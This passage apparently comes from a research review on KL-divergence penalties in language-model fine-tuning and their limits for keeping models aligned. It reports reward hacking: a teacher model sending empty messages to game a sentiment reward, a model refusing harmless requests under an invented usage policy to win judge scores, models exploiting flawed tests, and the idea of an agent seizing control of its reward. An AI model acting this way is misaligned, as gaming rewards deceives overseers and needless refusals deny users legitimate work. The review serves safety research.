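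In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate small probabilities without access to the model's weights by splitting each one into a product of larger ones. If one prompt in ten leads to a long response, one in ten of those to a very long one, and one in ten of those to an extreme one, the extreme case has a probability of one in 1,000. Each stage needs only a modest number of samples, and some estimates took as few as 200 responses in total. So far they have applied the method to overlong and repetitive output, not to harmful advice. Repetition is relevant to training without labels because some of the confidence rewards that He and colleagues tested led to it. The probabilities are for artificial prompts that the method generates, so they are useful for comparing models but don't predict how often users will see the behaviour.

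The most direct way to do that is to replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last response from past conversations and having a new model write its own. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), explains that ordinary safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent real use and are often recognisable as tests. Using about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI predicted how often 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour would occur. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly 10.

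OpenAI says the method can detect failures as rare as about one in 200,000 messages. The file-deleting model, at one case in 100,000, would fall narrowly within that limit. A replay of a million prompts should contain about ten of the dangerous ones, and a grader could catch the failures even though the average divergence had risen by only 0.00009 nats. If the dangerous prompt appeared once in ten million conversations, the same replay would probably miss it. OpenAI relies on adversarial testing and targeted analysis for failures that rare.

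## Can a capable optimiser stay within a KL limit and still behave badly?

An anchor does little to constrain behaviour on rare inputs, because those inputs barely affect the average divergence. But even if developers could measure the divergence on every prompt and hold it under a strict limit, a capable optimiser would still search for the policy that earns the most reward within that limit, and that policy might behave badly. Two theoretical papers from 2024 study this problem, one tracing it to the reference model and the other to the reward.

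### What an imitator can't rule out

A pretrained language model is a predictor of human text. Developers who anchor to it may trust the people who wrote the text, at least to avoid certain disasters, but the anchor measures distance from the model's guess about those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue in four steps that a strong optimiser can exploit the difference:

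1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor doesn't know what people would do, so it must leave some probability on actions they would never take.
2. An optimiser can find those actions and make them common.
3. Policies that earn close to the maximum reward tend to be simple, in the sense that a short program can describe them.
4. A careful predictor is especially slow to rule out simple behaviour.

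If all four hold, the reference model gives reward-maximising behaviour a fairly high probability, and the KL penalty for switching to it is low. Cohen and colleagues treat a near-maximal reward as a bad sign in itself. A reward rarely matches exactly what its designers want, and a capable enough agent might get more of it by seizing control of the reward than by doing its job.

A policy can be close to an imitator without being close to the people the imitator copies. Suppose a company's staff never delete a customer's records, but an imitator of them does so 0.1% of the time. Pretraining minimises the KL divergence of the staff from the imitator, which is only 0.001 nats here, so the imitator scores very well. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, because it sometimes does what they never do. With a limit of 1 nat from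 the imitator, an optimiser could raise the deletion rate to 22%.

The main theorem concerns an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction, which averages the predictions of every possible computer program. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, and it loses weight when it predicts badly. For any program in this mixture and any event that has never happened, such as the agent's millionth action, there is a second program that makes the same predictions until the event and pursues the reward afterwards. Past data cannot favour the first program because both have made identical predictions until now. The second is longer only by the instructions for the switch, which must describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for.

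If those instructions take 20 bits, the second program keeps at least 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) of the first one's weight. The same holds for every program in the mixture, so the predictor assigns reward-seeking after the event a probability of at least about one in a million. A policy that switches to reward-seeking at the event therefore has a total divergence of at most 20 × ln 2, or 13.9 nats, however many actions the agent takes over the rest of its life. The agent can also imitate the reference model until the event, so it uses none of the KL limit before then.

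The amount of training data doesn't appear in this bound. More data makes it only slightly harder to find a simple event that has never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. So even a developer with far more data could hardly loosen a safe KL limit. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that enormous datasets don't contain.

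KL divergence is still a much better measure to limit than total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on total variation distance, an optimiser makes only reward-maximising actions more likely, even if the reference model copies the trusted people perfectly. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference model gives zero probability.

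### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To test whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, an open pretrained model from 2023, to write conversations between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher by reinforcement learning and used the unmodified Mixtral both as the reference model and to write the student's replies. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the teacher a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. No person labelled the conversations.

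The researchers first tried the usual per-token KL penalty. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward could outweigh the penalty, and with a larger penalty the teacher never started to learn. So they built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over each 256-token episode. Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. They discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others.

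With a KL limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then usually replied with nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Empty turns use very few tokens, so the teacher could collect many more of these rewards before the episode ended. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. With a limit of 10 nats, it spent nearly all its KL budget on making empty messages more likely, with moderate success.

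GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts and nearly always preferred the teacher with less optimisation:

| Less optimised vs more optimised teacher | Less optimised judged better | Less optimised judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified vs 10 nats | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Unmodified vs 20 nats | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10 nats vs 20 nats | 82.3% | 85.7% |

Staying silent adds little KL divergence after the first few turns, because the reference model gives an empty turn a high probability once several have occurred. Suppose the reference model leaves the teacher's first turn empty 1% of the time. After one empty turn it leaves the next one empty 50% of the time, after two 80%, and after three or more 98%. A policy that always leaves every turn empty then adds ln 100, or 4.6 nats, on the first turn, 0.69 on the second, 0.22 on the third and 0.02 on each later one. The total is 6.1 nats for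 32 silent turns and only 6.8 for 64.

Doubling the length of this conversation nearly halves the KL per token, but the teacher stays just as silent. Cohen and colleagues found much the same when they retrained their teachers on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets. The divergence per token halved, yet empty turns were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. The researchers therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL. A limit on the average KL per token lets the total grow with the length of the conversation, so a switch in behaviour that would exceed the limit in a short conversation can stay within it in a long one.

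The experiment also illustrates how a reference model can differ from the people it imitates. A KL limit of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the reference model does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the policy is further from real teachers than from the reference model.

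The paper acknowledges that its experiment falls short of the theory. Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic algorithm, Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian predictor, and both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure. The observed failure was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. The third step of the argument also remains untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward. The argument fits safety training less closely still, because the reference model there has usually been instruction-tuned and no longer purely imitates people.

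### A pessimistic reference model

Cohen and colleagues propose anchoring instead to a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a low probability when there is uncertainty about what the trusted people would do. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any model of those people that is still plausible given the data. If one model gives two actions 70% and 30%, and another gives them 50% each, the pessimistic imitator gives them 50% and 30%. The remaining 20% is the probability that it stops and defers to a person.

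As long as the correct model of the people is among the candidates, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the people. The imitator gives zero probability to any action the people would never take, so no policy within a finite KL limit can take it. Lowering the threshold for plausibility makes the correct model more likely to stay among the candidates, but the candidates then disagree more and the imitator asks for help more often. An earlier theorem shows that the chance of asking falls towards zero over time.

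Nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a large language model, so nobody has tested it experimentally. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a step towards it, but they hesitate to recommend an ensemble where a catastrophe is possible, because every model in it could miss the same possibility.

Even a perfect version of the method would hold back useful behaviour. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* is that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. One commenter would reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps were unlike anything a person would do. Another replies that if developers can generalise from earlier rewards to a new situation, they can probably generalise from earlier examples of normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues accept much of the objection and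 expect their method to allow performance only somewhat above the human level.

### Rewards with extreme errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) keep the reference model unchanged and study the reward. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They write the reward as the true value of a response plus an error, and examine how often the reference model's responses have extreme errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with personal wealth. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, it falls at least as fast as some exponential curve.

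If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. We can build one by choosing a very high reward t and making responses that score above t just common enough to raise the average by a set amount, say 10. That takes a probability of about 10/t, so these responses become rarer as t grows. The total KL shrinks toward zero only if the KL contributed by each of these responses grows more slowly than t. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light one, where it is e⁻ᵗ.

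| Reward exceeded (t) | How often the policy exceeds it | KL with heavy tail (nats) | KL with light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the bottom row, the heavy-tailed policy behaves exactly like the reference model 99.999% of the time. Its average reward is at least 10 higher, but the KL has hardly changed. If the extreme rewards come from errors, the true value of its responses has hardly changed either. A companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, gives the example of an agent that maximises expected wealth and settles for a tiny chance of hacking its bank account to add an enormous number of zeros.

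Light-tailed errors are less dangerous if they are independent of the true value. When value and error are independent normal variables with equal variance, the policy that maximises reward within a KL limit of K nats raises the mean of each by √K standard deviations. At 9 nats, half of the gain in reward is error, but the true value still rises by three standard deviations. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value is unbounded, it can rise without limit under a weak enough KL penalty.

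Whether reward errors are independent of response quality matters as much as how heavy their tails are. Errors can average zero at every level of quality and still cause failure, for instance if they are large for mediocre responses and absent for very good ones. Selecting for ever higher rewards then mostly picks mediocre responses whose errors happen to inflate their reward, and the true value stops rising.

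Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores were mostly consistent with a light-tailed distribution. They also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that the larger model overrated. The best sequence was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it could have missed a heavier tail. They also stress that only some high-scoring policies are bad, and that training may never reach those.

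### What a ceiling on the reward changes

A majority-vote reward is always 0 or 1, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophe they describe. If the reward can't exceed 1, a response that appears once in 100,000 samples can add at most 0.00001 to the average. The earlier bound on changes in refusal rates also holds for the average of any reward between 0 and 1, so a tiny divergence allows only a small gain. Average log-probability, one of the confidence rewards, also has a ceiling, at zero.

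This is an advantage of voting over an open-ended score, but it only protects against large gains at tiny divergences. The KL limits developers have used are more than loose enough for a bounded reward to go wrong. The reward in the silent-teacher experiment was also capped, at 1 for each reply, and the teacher raised its total by fitting in more replies. Similarly, an agent that collects a vote at each of 1,000 steps can earn a total of up to 1,000.

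Even when the reward is a single vote, a policy can earn full reward with little divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers 0 to each maths question 5% of the time. A policy that always answers 0 would win every vote at a divergence of 3.0 nats per question. A policy that always gives the reference model's most common answer to each question would diverge less, by about 0.9 nats if that answer starts at 40%, so a KL penalty would favour it. But a KL limit of 10 nats allows both policies, and both earn full reward whether or not their answers are correct. A vote's errors also fail the independence condition, because they occur on exactly the questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

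Capping the reward doesn't limit harm either. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. If developers clip its rewards to a fixed range, the reward may penalise a ruinous loss no more than a large one.

### Measurements of over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure declines. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2022, using a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised against those, and tracked the score the large model gave the results. This score rose with the square root of the KL divergence at first, then levelled off or fell. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve it.

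Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the measurement with a 70-billion-parameter judge and asked how the safe budget depends on the data. They trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of the judge's comparisons. Rather than train a policy, they sampled 8,192 responses to each test prompt from the reference model. They then either kept the response with the highest score or reweighted all of them using the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

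Their theory predicts an achievable gain of roughly the square root of ln M or of K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds about ln M nats, more optimisation mostly exploits the reward model's mistakes. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises ln M only from 6.4 to 12.6, which would support a budget about twice as large and a gain about 40% greater. The measured peaks fitted the square root of ln M very well (R² = 0.992 for the smallest reward model), though ln M itself fitted almost as well (0.990).

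The same theory allows no gain without comparisons, because it assumes that the reference model contains no information about which responses are better. Majority voting uses no outside comparisons, so any gain from it must come from information already in the reference model.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured over-optimisation in actual training. They used a 120-billion-parameter model as the trusted judge and trained smaller judges on its scores, which ran from 0 to 9. When a policy trained against a small judge that scored responses without reasoning first, that judge's scores rose while the trusted judge's fell. In one such setting, they tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and all the policies exploited the judge in a similar way, even though its scores were capped at 9.

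Models trained with small judges that reasoned before scoring got high ratings from the trusted judge. One of them, trained without a KL penalty, learned to get these ratings by refusing harmless requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them, and adding a note praising its own refusal. Asked for a 350-word essay on habits to change, it replied that platform policy didn't allow it to write essays, and the trusted judge proposed a score of 9. A test that counted only refusals of harmful requests might rate such a model as very safe.

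The anchor helps in some settings. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the KL penalty than without it. When the reward model was fine-tuned to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty, so the penalty's value seems to depend on how easy the reward is to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) also modifies the reward. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on a reward model alone kept raising the reward score, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. Training stayed useful for longer when a language model read the responses as they were generated and wrote new penalties for the bad habits it found.

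Kwa and colleagues would not expect, from their theory, that light-tailed, independent errors would produce these declines. They think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the true value. Responses that a reward model overrates tend to have features people dislike, so optimising for the error lowers quality directly.

### Do trained models stay close to familiar behaviour?

Both theories describe policies that exist within a KL limit, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model samples. A run that draws 64 responses to each of 1,000 questions has about a 6% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million response, and no realistic run would sample the sequence that Kwa and colleagues' search algorithm found. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions near the starting model even without a penalty,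 and the Qwen Pilot Team found that it rarely promotes tokens the original model considered unlikely. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ProRL is a pretty hard counter* similarly says that training mostly reuses existing behaviour, and that enough pressure could create new behaviour but few developers apply it.

This is a good reason not to expect Kwa and colleagues' most extreme policies from today's training. It offers less reassurance about the silent teacher, which emerged from ordinary reinforcement learning within a strict KL limit. Empty turns are not bizarre outputs, and each one made the next more likely under the reference model. A model can also behave badly while writing text that the reference model rates as likely. In June 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute reported that models learned to exploit flawed tests with or without a KL penalty, and that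 their written reasoning reflected their conduct less with the penalty.

The reply also weakens as reference models become more capable. A stronger model may produce an exploit once in a hundred attempts that a weak model would produce once in a million. Training will then sample the exploit often, and raising its probability to 1 uses only 4.6 nats of KL divergence.

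## Which changes to the anchor protect more?

The usual anchor is a KL penalty of constant strength toward a frozen copy of the starting model, applied to every token but only on the task's own prompts. Developers can change each of these choices. The change with the best evidence is to compute the penalty on prompts that elicit the behaviour they want to keep. This requires a set of such prompts, which label-free training doesn't normally include.

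### Penalising drift on alignment prompts

In the earlier example with two weights, training on maths lowered the refusal rate from 90% to 67%. A change in the second weight would have restored it, but no term in the objective rewarded that change. A KL penalty on harmful requests does reward it, because the penalty is 0.20 nats at a refusal rate of 67% and falls to zero once the second weight has brought the rate back to 90%. The first weight can stay where the maths training put it. But if two behaviours depend on exactly the same weights, the penalty can only trade one off against the other.

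Because the reference model supplies the target, developers need a set of harmful requests but not, in principle, human-written refusals.

Researchers tested this kind of penalty in 2025 by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice while trying to confine the bad advice to medicine. They compared seven ways of using about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The KL penalty gave the best combination of narrow learning and general good behaviour. Adding the examples to the training data did not prevent broad misalignment. The comparison probably favours the penalty, because some of the example replies were not very well aligned. Adding them to the training data taught the model to imitate them, while the penalty only kept its predictions close to the reference model's.

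The protection also depended on the subject of the examples. In a second experiment, a small Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from data in which users proposed only correct answers, and it became more willing to confirm wrong ones. On questions about greatest common divisors, only examples on that subject prevented this, while examples of correcting users about capital cities did not.

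*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL penalty on safety examples and computes separate gradients for the task and the penalty at each training step. If following the task gradient would increase the penalty, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient. For example, if the task update to the weights is (3, −1) and the safety update is (0, 1), it changes the task update to (3, 0) before adding the two together.

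They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 labelled examples of sentiment classification, with 5% to 25% of them replaced by harmful requests and harmful answers. The results in the table are averages over five such proportions.

| Method | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 49.4% | 94.3% |
| 100 safety examples mixed in | 22.8% | 94.2% |
| SafeGrad, same number of examples | 4.0% | 93.7% |

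The KL penalty mattered most when safety examples were scarce. With only ten, the harmful rate was 4.6% under the KL penalty and 31.5% when the model instead learned to imitate written refusals. The full method used nearly four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning, partly because it also runs the reference model.

Two details limit how far this result applies to training without labels. The safety examples and the test requests came from versions of the same collection, so the result doesn't show that ten examples would protect against very different requests. Also, the two gradients conflicted on average only when the task data contained harmful examples. On clean data they were almost unrelated, so in label-free maths training the gradient correction would remove little, and most of the protection would have to come from the penalty.

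### Constraining a few tokens

Refusals often depend on a few words, so a penalty might need to cover only those. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in a method called PACT. They had an instruction-tuned Qwen model answer harmful requests and looked for tokens it made more probable than the pretrained version did. The 50 tokens with the largest average difference include "cannot" and "I", but also "or" and a comma. During fine-tuning, the penalty compares the probabilities of the model being trained with those of the reference model among these tokens only, using the task's own training examples.

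In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the scores of the 50 tokens cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%. Blocking the tokens instead raised the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could often respond safely without them.

The main test used 4,500 labelled examples of news classification and 500 harmful examples. The researchers added the parts of the method one at a time and measured how often the model gave harmful answers on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it did so for 7% of the requests.

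| Penalty | Harmful answers | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 89.9% |
| KL over all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Plus more weight on the most important tokens | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| Plus a corrected reference | 10.5% | 88.7% |
| Plus fading of the correction later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Restricting the anchor to certain tokens did little by itself. The largest improvement came from correcting the reference model's predictions. On a harmful training example, the reference model and the model being fine-tuned both predict the next token after a harmful request and the start of a harmful answer. By that point even the reference model may be likely to continue the harmful answer, so staying close to it protects little. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions the reference model makes when the user's request is removed.

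The condition most like label-free training on maths is the one with no harmful examples in the data. There, ordinary fine-tuning raised the harmful rate only from 7% to 8%, so there was almost no increase to prevent. PACT lowered the rate to 6% but also lowered accuracy by 2.3 points.

PACT chooses its tokens using harmful requests and a raw pretrained model, but needs no further safety data during training. Adapting it to honesty would be harder, because a false answer can use the same words as a true one.

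### Relaxing the penalty over time

A model can pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them. If a developer tells a model that it loves owls and has it write lists of numbers, a second copy of the same model fine-tuned on those lists may name the owl as its favourite animal more often, although no list mentions an animal. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning, and found it reliably only when both models had the same starting point. It matters for training without human labels because much of that training uses model-written text, and filtering the text for content doesn't remove the trait.

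Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested a KL penalty that stays at full strength for the first of three passes through the data, then declines steadily to zero. They trained five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on number lists or worked maths solutions from a teacher model with a favourite animal. With number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average probability of naming that animal by 3.0 percentage points, and the fading penalty reduced the rise to 0.2. With maths solutions, the penalty reduced the rise from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the average gain in maths accuracy fell from 23.0 points to 22.2. Llama 3 8B's gain fell further, from 34.8 points to 27.5.

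They also compared schedules on a small Qwen model that learned maths from solutions written in French. They then asked it questions in English and counted how often it replied in French.

| Penalty | Replies in French, average over training | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| None | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| First pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Full in first pass, then fading | 5.5% | 51.8% |
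| Constant | 4.3% | 38.2% |
| Rising from zero | 4.3% | 41.2% |
| Last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

The early penalties preserved much more of the maths learning than the constant one. The comparison is less fair to the late penalty, because the figures for French are averages over all of training. The late penalty's 39.1% includes two passes with no penalty, so the model may have been replying mostly in English by the end.

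A fading penalty needs no safety data, so it's easy to add to label-free training, but it's unclear whether it protects alignment. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to transmit misalignment in the same way but couldn't produce it reliably, so they couldn't test whether the penalty would suppress it. In Soligo and colleagues' experiments, misalignment spread once training continued without the penalty. The French habit didn't return like that, but a preference for a language may behave differently from a tendency to give harmful advice.

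### Replacing KL with chi-squared

The method that Huang and colleagues propose for preference training adds a chi-squared penalty, which is much harsher on large density ratios, to the KL penalty. For a response with density ratio z, the best policy satisfies

β(z + ln z) = reward + a constant

where a KL penalty alone gives β ln z on the left. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, KL alone lets a ratio grow to about exp(1/β), whereas the combined penalty limits it to roughly 1 + 1/β.

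In the earlier example, a reckless answer started at 10% and earned 1 more unit of reward than a careful one. At β = 0.1, the reckless answer's probability rises to 99.96% under KL alone and 72% under the combined penalty. An answer that starts at one in a million, with the same reward advantage, rises to 2.2% under KL alone but only to about nine in a million under the combined penalty. Much of this difference arises because the combined penalty is stronger overall. KL alone with β = 0.32 would also hold the reckless answer to 72%, and the rare answer would reach 23 in a million. In this example, the new shape of the penalty therefore lowers the rare answer's final probability by a factor of two or three.

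Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the method with DPO, using a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised online posts. At β = 0.05, the two were about level after one pass through the data, but after four passes the method's summaries beat a baseline 48% of the time, against 38% for DPO's. At β = 0.005 the gap was much wider, at 51.6% against 0.5%. This suggests that a badly chosen β does less harm with the combined penalty than with DPO. The method uses preference labels, but a developer could apply a chi-squared penalty to any reward, including a majority vote.

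*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to the situations an agent reaches as well as the actions it takes, because small changes in action can add up to a very different situation. In one simulation, a controller gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the controller's reward puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. Giving slightly less each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but it eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

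They prove a lower bound on the change in the true reward. Suppose the training reward has a correlation of r with the true one under the reference policy. If training raises the training reward by G standard deviations, the true reward rises by at least

(G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

standard deviations, where χ² is the divergence over situations and actions. With r = 0.8, G = 1 and χ² = 1, the guaranteed gain is half a standard deviation. At χ² = 4 the bound is negative, so it no longer rules out harm.

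| Training | Insulin: true reward (thousands) | Chatbot: true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on situations and actions | −48.9 | – |
| Chi-squared on situations and actions | −47.6 | – |

In the insulin simulation, nearly all the improvement came from including situations in the penalty, and the choice of divergence hardly mattered. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalties with and without situations are equivalent, so only the choice of divergence could make a difference. Its effect was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect situations to matter more for language models that use tools or hold long conversations.

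The method needs no safety data, but it requires training a second network to estimate which situations are typical of the reference policy. Its guarantee holds only if the two rewards are positively correlated. When the reward is a majority vote, the correlation is negative wherever the model's most common answer is wrong, so the guarantee fails there.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains the policy against the least favourable true reward that still has the stated correlation, r, with the training reward. This also leads to a chi-squared penalty, but when the training reward has a standard deviation of 1, its strength is √(1 − r²)/r instead of the √(1 − r²) in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. At r = 0.3, the new penalty is more than three times as strong. Across five simulated environments, the new method had a higher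 worst-case reward than Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but worst-case reward is what it optimises. Its higher average reward and lower variation over a wide range of correlations are more informative.

### Choosing and resetting the reference

An anchor pulls the fine-tuned model toward the reference model's behavior, so it can protect what alignment training added only if the reference model already has it. Suppose an instruction-tuned model refuses some request 90% of the time, while the raw pretrained model behind it refuses 20% of the time. If refusing and complying earn equal rewards, the best policy refuses as often as the reference model does. Anchoring to the instruction-tuned model would then preserve the 90% refusal rate, while anchoring to the raw model would push it down toward 20%.

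A reference can also lack behaviour that developers want to bring out. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (Cha and Cho, 2025) studies distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one and which often lose its rarer behaviours. The rarer a behaviour is in the reference, the larger the KL penalty for recovering it. At β = 0.1, the penalty for making a response nearly certain is 0.46 units of reward if the reference produces it 1% of the time, and 1.4 units if the reference produces it once in a million.

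Cha and Cho got higher rewards and steadier results by aligning the larger model before distilling it, both in simulations with clusters of points and in small language models. In the language-model test, the reference had 360 million parameters when alignment came first and 135 million when distillation came first, so size may explain part of the difference. The tests used artificial reward targets and did not measure refusals or honesty.

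Some developers replace the reference model with the current policy every so often, which weakens the anchor in a way that is easy to calculate. After one round, the best policy is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/β). If that policy becomes the reference for a second round with the same reward, the new optimum is

π₀ × exp(r/β) × exp(r/β) = π₀ × exp(2r/β)

up to rescaling. After k rounds the exponent is kr/β, which is the optimum of a single run with a coefficient of β/k. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore end in the same place as one round at β = 0.1.

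| Rounds at β = 1 | Probability of the reckless answer | Divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 2.30 |

No single round moves the policy more than 0.12 nats from its latest reference. A developer who logged only that figure would see ten small steps, even though the policy had changed from usually careful to almost always reckless. Multiplying β by the planned number of rounds would cancel the effect without requiring safety data, as would measuring distance from a saved copy of the original model.

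The calculation assumes that every round reaches its optimum and that the reward doesn't change between rounds. A majority-vote reward stays the same as long as the same answer keeps winning.

### When the code applies a different penalty

Two training programs with the same β can push a model in different directions. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two common estimates of the KL divergence, the plain log-ratio and Schulman's corrected version. Code can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. Both estimates are correct on average, but the resulting gradient can still be wrong.

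Suppose the reference model refuses a request 90% of the time and the trained model now refuses it only 10% of the time. An anchor should push the refusal rate back up. For a single-token response, the average push on the log-odds of refusing, per unit of β, is as follows.

| Estimate and placement | Push toward refusing | Training in Shah and colleagues' main experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, in the reward | +0.40 | Stable |
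| Log-ratio, in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| Corrected estimate, in the reward | −0.40 | Partial or complete collapse |
| Corrected estimate, in the loss | +0.80 | Stable |

The first row is the true gradient of reverse KL. In the second row, the code treats the sampled responses as fixed and lowers their log-probabilities. Since probabilities add up to 1, these updates average to zero and leave only noise, however large β is.

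The third row has the wrong sign because the corrected estimate is never negative. A sampled refusal has a log-ratio of −2.2, which correctly acts as a bonus, but its corrected estimate is 5.8, compared with 1.3 for a sampled harmful answer. Using the corrected estimate in the reward therefore penalizes the refusal more than the harmful answer. In the fourth row, the same estimate produces the gradient of forward KL, which pulls the model toward the reference but is a different penalty from the one in the stated objective.

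Shah and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on maths problems with known answers. Putting the log-ratio in the reward gave better results than putting the corrected estimate in the loss, including on physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training task. They didn't test safety, but the correction requires no additional data or compute. In other experiments, a finding that an anchor did nothing is weak evidence if the code put the plain log-ratio in the loss.

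### What current recipes do

Published recipes differ by the type of reward. KL penalties remain common in preference training, where the reward model is easy to exploit. Among recipes for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) keeps the penalty and puts it in the loss, while DAPO (2025) drops it. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 drop it too. Shah and colleagues found the penalty useful when the model generating the responses lags several updates behind the one in training, where even a coefficient of 0.005 stabilized otherwise unstable runs. They note that regularly resetting the reference can recover the performance lost to the penalty, as we would expect if resetting loosens the anchor.

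Most of the label-free recipes described earlier also have no anchor, and the one with a coefficient of 0.1 pulls the model only toward the previous step's policy. None of them adds a separate penalty on harmful requests.
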